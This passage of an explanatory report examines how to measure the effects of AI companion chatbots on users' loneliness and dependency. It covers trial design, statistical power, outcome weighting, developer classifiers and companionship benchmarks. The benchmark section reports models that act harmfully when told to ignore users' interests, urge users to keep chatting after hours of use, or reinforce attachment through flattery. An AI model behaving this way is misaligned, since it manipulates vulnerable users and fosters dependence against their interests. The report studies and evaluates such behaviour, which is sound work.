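The researchers assigned only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to talk, so the results don't establish that heavy use harmed them. Suppose the nurse joins the trial and his sister falls ill in the second week. He feels lonelier, sees less of his friends and talks to the chatbot for longer each night. His data will link heavy use to loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on him or helped a little. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for something that happened later.

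Heavy use may be harmful. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to talk with an AI system for five minutes a day and others for thirty. The MIT and OpenAI trial provides little evidence about very heavy use, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and nobody averaged as much as 28.

The paper's first version, from March 2025, emphasized differences between the conditions more. The researchers reported that people were less lonely after the study, especially if they had used an engaging voice. Because everyone used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness would have fallen without one. Another problem was that they had adjusted the comparison between voices for how long each person used the chatbot every day.

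The assigned voice may affect how long people talk. Adjusting for talking time, or for anything else that happens after assignment, can therefore create a difference where none exists. In the invented example below, everyone starts equally lonely, and half of each group later has a bad month. The voice makes people talk four minutes longer but doesn't affect loneliness.

| | Daily minutes with text | Daily minutes with voice | Loneliness at the end |
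|---|---|---|---|
| People who have a good month | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| People who have a bad month | 8 | 12 | 50 |

Both groups average 45, so a direct comparison correctly finds no effect. But among people who talked for 8 minutes a day, text users score 50 and voice users score 40. A researcher who compares people with equal use will wrongly conclude that the voice reduces loneliness by 10 points.

The example doesn't prove that this happened in the trial, but it shows why the October 2025 revision is the better guide. In that version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness or socialising, and treat the link with voluntary use as a separate finding.

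The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that voice and topic are harmless. With nine conditions, there are only about 109 people in each. Researchers can combine conditions, for example by comparing everyone who used text with everyone who used a neutral voice, about 327 people per group. A simple comparison of that size would still often miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's starting scores would help.

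The trial also lost many participants. Shi and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, report that 2,539 people enrolled and that the researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey and 379 for other reasons. Exclusions like these can make the groups less comparable, despite random assignment, if one condition puts off a particular kind of person.

People who disliked confiding in a machine may have been more likely to drop out when the researchers asked them to do it every day. Among the 981 participants who remained, 31.6% of those assigned to personal topics had said before the conversations began that they would choose an AI for discussing personal issues, compared with 20.2% of those assigned to impersonal topics. Groups of this size would rarely differ so much by chance. Shi and colleagues adjusted for these starting preferences, but the groups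 may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

### Matching Replika users on Reddit

Researchers can study longer periods by using existing records. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study by Yunhao Yuan, Talayeh Aledavood and others, who analysed the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users. They compared each user's posts from the year before the user first mentioned Replika with those from the year after.

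They also needed to know how the posts of similar people who didn't use Replika had changed over the same period. So they compared users with non-users who had similar propensity scores, which estimate from someone's earlier behaviour how likely they were to take up Replika. Suppose 4% of posts in both groups mention loneliness in the first year, and the share rises to 7% among users and 5% among non-users in the second. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the non-users' increase of 1 point from the users' increase of 3 points, which gives an estimated effect of 2 points.

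In the real data, Replika users wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief than the comparison group. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The study's method can show causation only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika, so the university's description of it as "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of AI companions is too strong. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Those circumstances could change people with or without Replika. Matching users on their earlier posts doesn't solve this problem, because a divorce may happen after those posts but before the person starts using Replika.

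The Reddit study also can't date the start of Replika use precisely or measure loneliness directly. Someone may use Replika for months before mentioning it in public. People who join a forum about AI companions may write more about loneliness because other members discuss it, without feeling any lonelier. Aledavood says that "over time, people stop reaching out", but Reddit posts don't record whether somebody has stopped ringing their friends. The study is a good reason to run a long trial with lonely users, but it is weak evidence of how much harm such a trial would find.

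### How many people a study needs

To choose a sample size, researchers first decide on the smallest effect they would want to detect. They also choose the study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Most aim for 80% power and use a two-sided 5% test, which looks for both benefit and harm and gives a false alarm in 5% of studies when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is then:

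n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | About 63 |
| 0.20 SD | About 390 |
| 0.10 SD | About 1,570 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Shi and colleagues calculated that they needed 64 people per condition to detect an effect of 0.5 SD in their five-minute experiments. Effects over weeks are usually much smaller, and the deactivation experiment found a difference in loneliness of only about 0.10 SD.

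These figures include only people who finish the study. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users again after about a year, only 37% completed the second survey. At that rate, a trial that needs 1,570 people per group at the end would have to start with about 4,200 per group, or 8,400 in total.

Over a year, some participants may also stop following their assignment. Suppose a companion app lowers its users' loneliness by 0.20 SD, but after some months only 60% of the app group still use it, while 10% of the comparison group have started using one. The groups then differ by only 50 percentage points in use, so the difference in loneliness between them shrinks to 0.10 SD. Researchers should still compare the groups as assigned, because people who keep using an app for a year differ from those who give it up, and leaving out everyone who didn't follow their assignment would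 bias the comparison. They should also plan for the smaller effect and check how far the assignment changed behaviour. When Fréget and colleagues checked this, they found that asking French adults to have daily personal conversations with AI substantially increased their use of it for social and emotional purposes.

Measuring each person more often reduces the number of participants a trial needs. Much of the variation in loneliness comes from lasting differences between people, and researchers can adjust for some of it by measuring loneliness before assignment. If scores before and after assignment correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the required number by 0.7², or 49%, from about 1,570 to 800 per group. Averaging three later measurements instead of using one cuts it to about 490, if all the measurements are equally correlated. The trial then estimates the average effect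 over those three dates, so an effect that appears only at the end of the year could be harder to detect.

### Dropout, changing models and biased answers

Recruiting more people replaces the participants lost to dropout, but it doesn't correct the bias. Suppose an app makes half its users 10 points less lonely and the other half 10 points lonelier, so that its average effect is zero. If 80% of those it helped answer the last survey and only 40% of the others do, the app will appear to reduce loneliness by 3.3 points. A sample ten times larger would shrink the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 3.3 points off.

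Researchers should pay people for completing surveys whether or not they still use the app, and keep final surveys short. To test how much the result depends on people who stopped responding, they can recalculate it assuming those people fared badly.

The AI may change during the year. If everyone in a trial starts in January and the company replaces its model in June, researchers can't separate the effect of six months' use from that of the new model. They could run an open model unchanged on their own servers, but by the time they publish, it would be well behind the models people are using. For a product already on sale, it is probably better to record every update and recruit people in monthly batches, so that an update reaches some in their second month and others in their eighth. It also helps to repeat a study with another model, as Shi and colleagues did when they ran their conversation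 experiment with GPT-4o and again with Claude Opus 4.6.

When a study compares people who use an AI with people who don't, participants know which group they are in, and this may affect their answers. PsyPost makes this point about the trial in which Replika eased loneliness among Chinese students. The researchers questioned the students after one, three and five months. One precaution is to give the comparison group an activity that sounds equally promising, and to ask everyone before the trial how much they expect to benefit. When researchers compare two versions of a chatbot, they can often avoid telling people which one they have.

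Researchers can also ask about specific events, so that answers depend less on people's feelings. Researchers in the French trial asked about meals eaten alone, which people can count. A friend or relative can say how often they have heard from the participant, though they will probably know about the app too. Usage logs are more accurate than people's guesses about their own use, but not everyone will share them. Zhang and colleagues found differences between Character.AI users who donated their chats and those who didn't, and adjusted their analysis for those differences.

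Measuring many outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If an app has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. They can reduce this risk by preregistering the study, which means publishing their plan before they see the results. The plan should name one main outcome, the date of measurement, the groups they will report separately and the rules for excluding people. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) sets out such a plan for the French trial. It separates the survey analysis of how AI use relates to loneliness from the randomised comparison, which would test whether AI affects loneliness.

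Preregistration doesn't turn a correlation into a causal effect. OpenAI describes its trial with MIT as preregistered and designed to reveal causes. The comparisons between assigned voices and topics can do that, but the link between loneliness and how much people chose to use the chatbot is still a correlation.

### A feasible one-year trial

To test whether companion apps benefit people like the nurse, researchers could recruit adults who want to try one but have never used one regularly. The results would therefore apply to people who choose companions, not to the general public. Half would get a free one-year subscription to an existing app. The other half would agree not to start using a companion during that year and would get the free subscription afterwards, which gives them a reason to stay in the study. Both groups could keep using AI assistants for work.

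The main outcome would be loneliness, averaged over months 6, 9 and 12. With the correlation of 0.7 assumed earlier, the researchers would need about 490 people per group at the end to detect a difference of 0.10 SD. If 70% of participants stayed, they would need to enroll 700 per group, or 1,400 in total, compared with 981 in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Keeping 70% for a year would take generous payments and persistent reminders.

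| Time | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Month −1 | Loneliness, wellbeing, ties with others, goals for work and family, and expectations of the app; daily questions about mood and social contact for one week |
| Month 0 | Loneliness again, followed by random assignment |
| Months 1 and 3 | Loneliness and time with others; liking and wanting in the app group |
| Month 6 | All the month −1 measures except expectations, plus dependency, recent decisions and a short survey of a friend or relative |
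| Month 9 | Loneliness and time with others; liking and wanting in the app group |
| Month 12 | The month 6 measures again |
| Month 13 | Daily mood, sleep and social contact during a planned week without the app; loneliness in both groups |

The month before assignment would serve as a trial run. People who missed either of the first two surveys would not be assigned to a group, so losing them couldn't make the groups differ. The researchers would also collect usage logs from those willing to share them and record which model the app was running.

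A clinician should contact anyone whose answers suggest they are in danger, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group is doing much worse. The company could supply the app and the logs, but researchers with no stake in the company should analyse the results.

The planned week without the app comes after the main measurements so that it can't affect them. Some people in the app group will have stopped using the app by then, and the researchers should survey them too.

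## Combining the measures into one judgement

A long trial will often show gains on some outcomes and losses on others, so researchers need a rule for reaching an overall judgement. They can combine the results in a weighted index, report separate scores, or require gains on some outcomes and limit how large a loss is acceptable on others. These rules can lead to different judgements from the same data.

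Suppose 2,000 adults take part in a one-year trial, half of them with a companion app and half without. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome after a year | App group compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Mood | 0.30 SD better |
| Lasting wellbeing | No difference |
| Time with other people | 0.15 SD less |
| Dependency score | 0.10 SD worse |
| People whose dependency harms them | 6%, compared with 3% |

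The average effects have a margin of error of about 0.06 SD either way. The researchers asked both groups about dependency on any chatbot or phone app so they could compare the answers. Dependency rose steeply in about 30 of the 1,000 app users and barely changed in the rest.

### Three rules applied to one app

To calculate a weighted index, researchers multiply each effect by a weight and add up the results. If the first four outcomes each get a quarter of the weight, the index is (0.30 + 0 − 0.15 − 0.10) ÷ 4, or about +0.01 SD, which is a very small net benefit from the app.

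The index depends largely on the weights, and also on the choice of questionnaires. If the other three outcomes share the remaining weight equally, the index is positive when mood gets more than about 22% of the total. Adding a second mood scale with the same result, and weighting all five scores equally, raises the index from 0.01 to 0.07 even though nobody's life has changed. Using an index also means treating an SD of mood as worth as much as an SD of time with friends, although the SD only describes how much people differ.

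Separate scores avoid these problems, but they leave readers to make the overall judgement themselves. If users' mood improves but they see less of their friends, the company can advertise the first result while a critic cites the second. Separate averages also don't show whether the same people felt better and saw less of their friends. Researchers should therefore report how many people gained on one outcome and lost on another.

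Medical researchers use limits on losses in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Suppose the rule is that the app must raise mood or wellbeing by at least 0.10 SD, reduce time with others by no more than 0.10 SD, and lead to harmful dependency in no more than two extra people per 100. The app meets the first requirement and fails the other two.

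| Rule | Verdict on the invented app |
|---|---|
| Index with equal weights | Almost no net effect (+0.01 SD) |
| Index with 50% on mood, 20% on wellbeing and 15% on each of the others | Beneficial (+0.11 SD) |
| Index with 10% on mood, 40% on wellbeing and 25% on each of the others | Slightly harmful (−0.03 SD) |
| Separate scores | Mixed, with no overall verdict |
| Limits on losses | Fails |

Limits create sharp boundaries where none exist. If the limit is 0.10 SD, an app that reduces people's contact with others by 0.09 SD passes and one that reduces it by 0.11 SD fails, though nobody would notice the difference. Several losses just inside the limits can also add up. Setting a limit requires a value judgement, just as setting a weight does. With a limit of 0.20 SD on lost contact, the app's estimated loss of 0.15 SD would pass, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.21, so the researchers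 couldn't rule out a loss above the limit.

Setting limits on harm is probably the best way to decide whether a product is acceptable, because a pleasant experience can't cancel a serious harm. Researchers should also publish the separate scores, and combine them into an index only to compare products that stay within the limits.

### Whether better mood can make up for dependency

By a hedonist standard, a large enough gain in mood can outweigh dependency. For example, someone with six months to live who enjoys talking to an app all night may lose little by being unable to stop. Clinicians would be wrong to treat that person's dependency as a harm that no benefit could offset.

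The tradeoff is less attractive for most people, because a warm chatbot's appeal can fade while attachment to it grows, as Kirk and colleagues found. Part of the gain in mood may also be relief from a problem the app created. If the nurse is restless all day because he wants to talk to his character, a mood survey after each chat will record his relief but not the restlessness before it.

The gains and the harms may also fall on different people. In the invented trial, about 970 app users may have enjoyed a better mood without becoming dependent, while 30 others lost sleep or neglected work. The nurse can accept that risk for himself but not for the other users.

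A gain in a person's mood should offset only that person's own dependency, and only if the gain appears when mood is sampled at random times of day and lasts through the year. The person should also still choose the app after considering the drawbacks of depending on it.

### When averages mislead

In the invented trial, lasting wellbeing did not change on average. The app may have affected nobody's wellbeing, or the two-thirds of participants with close friends may have gained 0.15 SD while the third without them lost 0.30 SD, which averages to zero. If 60% of the app's real customers had no close friends, the same effects would produce an average loss of 0.12 SD. A trial's average can therefore be wrong for a product simply because the participants differ from the product's users.

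Liu and colleagues sorted the 404 companion-chatbot users in their survey into seven types.

| Type of user | Share | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Low | Below average |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | Below average | High |
| Lonely light | 15% | High | About average |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | High | High |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Low | Lowest |
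| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | High | About average |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Average | Below average |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users had similarly high scores for problematic use, but the lonely moderate users were lonelier by about 0.9 standard deviations. The fulfilled users had the longest sessions and said chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. A rule that flagged everyone with a high problematic-use score would treat the two types alike.

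The types are less distinct than their names suggest. Liu and colleagues checked them with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people resemble their own group much more than any other. The score was −0.04, so the groups overlap heavily. They also used loneliness to form the groups, so large differences in loneliness between the groups are unsurprising.

Sahandi and Banks avoided that circularity by grouping people only by how they related to their AI, then comparing the groups' wellbeing on seven-point scales. They formed the groups using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that finds people with similar patterns of answers. The questions used for grouping covered practical motives, how enriching and how coordinated the exchanges felt, whether the AI seemed able to feel, and how far it had become part of the person's sense of self.

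| Profile, from least to most bonded | Share | Need for connection met | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Intimate-casual | 36% | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Intimate-bonded | 7% | 6.0 | 2.6 |

The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in how far people's need for connection was met, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. This is partly because the connection questions were about how talking to the AI affected people's feelings of closeness, while the loneliness questions were about life in general. People with a close bond with the AI were therefore certain to score higher on connection.

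The most bonded users were also the least lonely, contrary to the stereotype that people who bond with chatbots are isolated. But there were only about 30 of them, and the survey can't show whether the bond eased their loneliness or whether less lonely people form such bonds more easily. The number of profiles was also partly a judgement. Six scored best on one standard measure of fit, but Sahandi and Banks kept five because the sixth only split existing groups.

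Neither typology is ready for deciding who should have a companion app. A simpler characteristic, such as how many people a participant can confide in, is a better basis for reporting results by group.

### Whether AI companions deepen inequality

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that differences between users follow a pattern in which the socially rich get richer. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the argument is that people with strong family ties and friendships tend to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, while lonely people and those with little access to mental health care are more likely to use them as a substitute. People who use them as a substitute then get less practice with other people, and their social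 skills may decline, which makes human company harder still.

The three researchers borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when gaps in several layers of protection line up. They consider regulation the most urgent gap, because many countries treat AI companions as ordinary consumer apps. They recommend age-appropriate design, limits on manipulative features, compulsory crisis-response procedures, and support for human connection.

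The paper is a framework built on existing studies, so its argument is only as strong as those studies. The Character.AI survey gives reasonable support to the claim that isolated people rely on AI more, and *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (2026) cites research linking lower wellbeing to greater reliance on AI for emotional support. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), some users said a companion had made them more confident with people, while others wanted human company less.

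The claim that isolated people fare worse because of AI is much less certain. Liu and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Longer sessions went with more loneliness among people who especially enjoyed the company of someone close to them, though this result was only just statistically significant. The three-week trial of sycophantic advice found no sign of stronger effects among people with weak social ties. No trial has tested whether AI companions erode social skills over years.

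Earlier research on the internet is a reason to keep checking. According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut's team found small increases in loneliness among new internet users in the 1990s, but these had largely disappeared when the team returned to the same households. In a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less.

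Inequality can also grow when every group benefits. If a companion app improves wellbeing by 0.20 SD among well-connected people and by 0.05 SD among isolated people, both groups gain and the gap between them widens. Withdrawing the app would narrow the gap but leave both groups worse off. Researchers should therefore report the effect on the worst-off group as well as the gap.

### Harms too rare for a trial to detect

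Some possible harms, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode, are so severe that even a tiny increase in risk matters. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* analysed 981 people. If a trial of that size recorded no cases of a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 981, or 1 in 327, because at that risk a trial would have a 5% chance of recording no cases. In an app with 20 million users, the number of people harmed could therefore be anything from zero to about 61,000.

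A trial with a comparison group would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 case in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000.

Trials may also leave out the people most at risk. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out that the MIT and OpenAI trial excluded under-18s, whose social skills are still developing. Cathy Fang, who led the trial, said she would like to study vulnerable people more closely in a follow-up.

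Rare benefits are just as easy to miss. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 said without prompting that the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have recovered anyway. But someone who counts every reported death against a companion app should also consider whether the app has prevented any.

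Researchers should keep rare, severe harms out of any index, because they would barely move the average. Independent clinicians can review each case. Researchers can also compare the earlier AI use of people admitted to hospital in a crisis with that of similar people who were not, and companies can watch for warning signs across all their users. Simple precautions, such as directing a suicidal user to human help, make sense before anyone has proved that an app causes harm. Withdrawing an app needs stronger evidence, because the app could also be keeping some people safe.

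### Who should set the weights

Users know best what the relationship gives them, and they live with most of the results. The nurse may think calmer nights are worth seeing his colleagues less often. But an app can shape its users' preferences, and asking only current users misses those who left because it made them miserable. Researchers should ask people what they value before they start using an app, then ask both current and former users later.

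Clinicians know what severe depression or lost sleep does to people, but they mostly meet people who are struggling, so they may overestimate how often AI companions cause problems. Developers understand their products and hold the usage data, but they have a financial reason to give mood and satisfaction more weight than time away from the app. The public has a legitimate interest in effects on partners, children and health services, though people who find AI relationships distasteful may undervalue what users gain.

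Users could weigh the benefits against each other, clinicians could set limits on harm to health, and a panel drawn from the public could set limits on harm to other people. Developers could comment but not vote. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports on a Stanford workshop, co-organised with Anthropic, that brought together researchers, people from industry and civil society leaders. A panel that sets weights would also need users and clinicians.

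Researchers could estimate how much weight each measure deserves by asking people to make many choices between two possible years, such as one with better moods and one with more evenings among friends. Choosing is easier than giving percentages, because few people know whether friendship deserves 20% or 30%. Researchers should also publish the range of weights over which the verdict holds, so that readers who would weight the measures differently can tell whether they would reach the same verdict.

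### A proposed core set

Studies would be easier to compare if they all measured a few of the same outcomes. The set below is a proposal, and its thresholds are untested judgements. Except for severe events, each threshold is a difference from the comparison group.

| Outcome | Reason to include it | When to measure | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting wellbeing (WHO-5) | Covers life outside the chat | Start, then every 3 months | 0.10 SD lower |
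| Loneliness (short UCLA scale) | Many people use companions to relieve it | Start, then every 3 months | 0.10 SD higher |
| Time with other people | Can fall before anyone feels lonely | A week of daily questions at the start and every 6 months | 0.10 SD less |
| Harmful dependency | Averages can hide a small group | Start, then every 3 months | 2 more people per 100 |
| Important decisions people would now make differently | Advice can do harm without affecting mood | Every 6 months | 5 more decisions per 100 |
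| Severe events | Trials are too small to compare them | As soon as anyone reports one | One case with a plausible link to the AI |

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships among the fundamental harms that companions could cause. This is a reason to include people's decisions and their time with others in the overall judgement. The paper describes its account of how these harms arise as speculative, which is another reason to measure them.

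The threshold of 0.10 SD is deliberately low. It matches the effect on loneliness in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, so a threshold of 0.50 SD would probably never trigger a warning. When a measure crosses a threshold, researchers should look for the cause and check which users are affected, but a ban shouldn't follow automatically.

A small trial can neither raise these warnings reliably nor rule them out. With 200 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.14 SD, even after adjusting for people's starting scores. An app with no effect on loneliness would cross the threshold by chance in about one check in twelve, and a measured effect of zero wouldn't rule out a harm of 0.10 SD. With 1,000 people per group, the margin falls to about 0.06 SD, so a measured effect of zero would rule out a harm of 0.10 SD.

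The set excludes momentary mood because an improvement that ends with the chat shouldn't determine the overall judgement. Researchers can still measure mood to find out why people keep coming back. They should also ask single people and couples each year whether they are getting the family life they said they wanted.

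## Tracking outcomes in a product in use

Companies change their chatbots faster than anyone can complete a one-year trial. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on safety tests, the company updated or replaced ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026. Between trials, developers have to rely on proxies, which are quick measures used in place of slow or costly ones. For example, a company can count late-night conversations today, but it needs months to learn whether users are losing touch with their friends.

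### What a developer can observe

| Signal | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a classifier flags as lonely or dependent | Users rely on the chatbot for comfort | Some people are role-playing, and some lonely people never mention it |
| Surveys of randomly chosen users | How users think their lives are going | Many won't answer, and people who have left aren't asked |
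| Late-night use | Lost sleep | Some people work night shifts |
| Use that rises every month | Growing dependency | The user may have found more tasks for it |
| Fewer mentions of friends | A shrinking social life | People often discuss friends only when something is wrong |
| Deleting the app and coming back | Failed attempts to stop | The user may have been saving money or changing phones |
| Staying after saying goodbye | Difficulty leaving, or pressure from the chatbot | The user may have remembered another question |

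The nurse could trigger several of these signals without being in trouble. He chats at one in the morning because his shift ends at midnight. He may mention his sister less because they now speak every Sunday and he doesn't need to discuss her with the app. Comparing his use with his past use would show that he has always chatted late, but it wouldn't explain why he mentions his sister less. A developer has better grounds for concern when several signals change together, for example if the nurse's conversations run later than they used to, he complains of tiredness, and he has twice deleted the app and returned.

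Failed attempts to cut down are among the clearest signs of dependency, but companies see only some of them. Someone who resolves every evening to stop by eleven may never tell the chatbot. People who delete the app for good disappear from the data, though sending them a short survey would fill part of this gap.

When a user says goodbye, the chatbot's behaviour is easier to interpret than the user's. A user who stays for another 20 messages may be lonely or just enjoying the conversation. If the chatbot says it would be sad without them, the developer can see a problem without guessing at the user's state of mind, and can test for such replies before release.

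### How OpenAI classified conversations

A conversation classifier is usually a language model that answers a fixed question about a transcript, such as whether the assistant called the user "honey". OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 of them for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Five looked for broad themes in a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these found its theme, the system ran the related classifiers from a set of 20 narrower ones, for things like seeking support or expressing affection. This saved work because most conversations contained little emotion.

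The researchers applied the classifiers to more than 3 million conversations. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered most classifiers rarely or never, while a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations.

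To see how people changed, the researchers fitted a straight line to each power user's daily share of flagged conversations. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a few rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else in those users' lives had caused the increases.

They also showed users an 11-question survey in a pop-up and received 4,076 responses. About 400 respondents had enough conversations in English to compare their answers with the classifiers' results. The classifiers flagged more conversations from those who considered ChatGPT a friend, which suggests that they detect something real. But a person who thinks of a chatbot as a friend will probably talk to it like one, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers can identify people whose lives are getting worse.

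People chose whether to answer the survey, and its pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones. Other companies could avoid these weaknesses by inviting a random sample of users on every device, paying them to answer, and sending reminders to those who don't.

Longer conversations also produce more false alarms if researchers check every message and flag the whole conversation when any message triggers a classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages. It will flag about 5% of ten-message conversations and 63% of 200-message ones, even if none contains any sign of dependence. Heavy users would then look more dependent simply because they talk for longer.

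### Company figures on emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and described them as developing "a potentially unhealthy bond". That goes further than OpenAI's wording, since attachment isn't necessarily harmful. DIGIT reports that the same release put the share of messages showing such signs at 0.03%. Neither figure shows whether the same people are counted every week. If they aren't, the number affected over a year could be much larger than 1.2 million.

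By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them would have shown these signs.

Rare problems are hard to count accurately. Suppose 0.15% of users are dependent, and a classifier flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 dependent people and 9,985 others, so 88% of its flags would be false alarms. With so many false alarms, a company should not restrict anyone's account because of a single flag. If the number of dependent users doubled, the share of users flagged would rise only from 1.13% to 1.27%, an increase the company could easily miss.

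OpenAI also tests models before release. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an emotional reliance test in October 2025. The test checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. In a later version, an AI model plays a user in a long conversation designed to be difficult, and the score is the share of the chatbot's replies that follow the rules.

| Model | Emotional reliance score |
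|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 0.965 |

In OpenAI's tests, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.1% to 3.9% between June and August, though OpenAI did not count the difference as statistically significant. When it tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, and it said it would investigate why the results differed. If simulated conversations can't reliably predict how a model behaves with real users, they are even weaker evidence of what happens to those users afterwards.

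OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests with under-18 protections switched on. In tests with simulated users, two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their predecessors.

Anthropic has published similar work on Claude, including the study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues. Anthropic's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies counted different things. Google DeepMind's trial by Akbulut and colleagues did not track Gemini's ordinary users.

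### Benchmarks for companionship and boundaries

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts and scores the replies, so outsiders can compare products without access to any company's logs. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, *INTIMA*, to test how models respond to people who seek companionship. They read 53 detailed Reddit posts about bonds with chatbots, identified common themes such as loneliness, love and preferring AI to people, and had three language models write 368 prompts based on those themes.

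Another model, Qwen-3, then checked the replies for four behaviours that reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, humanlike expressions, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. It also checked for four that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human company or declining to be treated as a person.

All four models tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 favoured companionship the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to direct people to human company when they talked about friendship or love, but among the least likely to set boundaries when they revealed a vulnerability such as grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

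INTIMA measures what chatbots do, and the behaviours it counts as reinforcing companionship may not all be bad for people. A follow-up question can count as trying to keep the user talking, but it may also be what a worried person needs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health over a month. Longer replies in INTIMA were also more likely to show any of the behaviours, so a model's score depends partly on the length of its replies.

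Using more than one judge makes the ratings more reliable. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's measures with a panel of three AI judges, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. But AI judges can all make the same mistake, such as rating politeness as sycophancy.

According to Built In, HumaneBench uses 800 scenarios to score models on eight principles of respect for human wellbeing. ForkLog reports that all 15 models tested in 2025 behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 10 started acting harmfully when told to ignore people's interests. Some also encouraged users to keep chatting after hours of use. The test is a useful check on companies that write their own instructions for a model, since those instructions could cause this behaviour by accident or on purpose. The models it covered are now out of date, as are those in the INTIMA results.

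More recent benchmarks use longer conversations or focus on relationships:

- *CompanionBench* (2026) holds conversations in Chinese and English, and tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Models built for role-play came near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive.
- Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, gave 32 models a questionnaire that measures anxiety and avoidance in people's close relationships. They then tested selected models in situations such as resolving a conflict with a friend or partner.
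- MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents results for ten models from 48,540 simulated conversations. It covers social relationships as well as health, learning and work.

Simulated users can't lose a friend or regret a decision. HumaneBench's developer acknowledges in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that a test of single replies can't show whether a model fosters dependence, because that requires tracking patterns over time. No published study appears to have shown that better scores on any of these benchmarks predict better outcomes for real users months later. The OpenAI and MIT researchers listed this as an open question in 2025. For now, benchmarks are most useful for catching behaviour that is objectionable in itself, such as telling a lonely person that they don't need friends.

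### Checking a proxy against a later outcome

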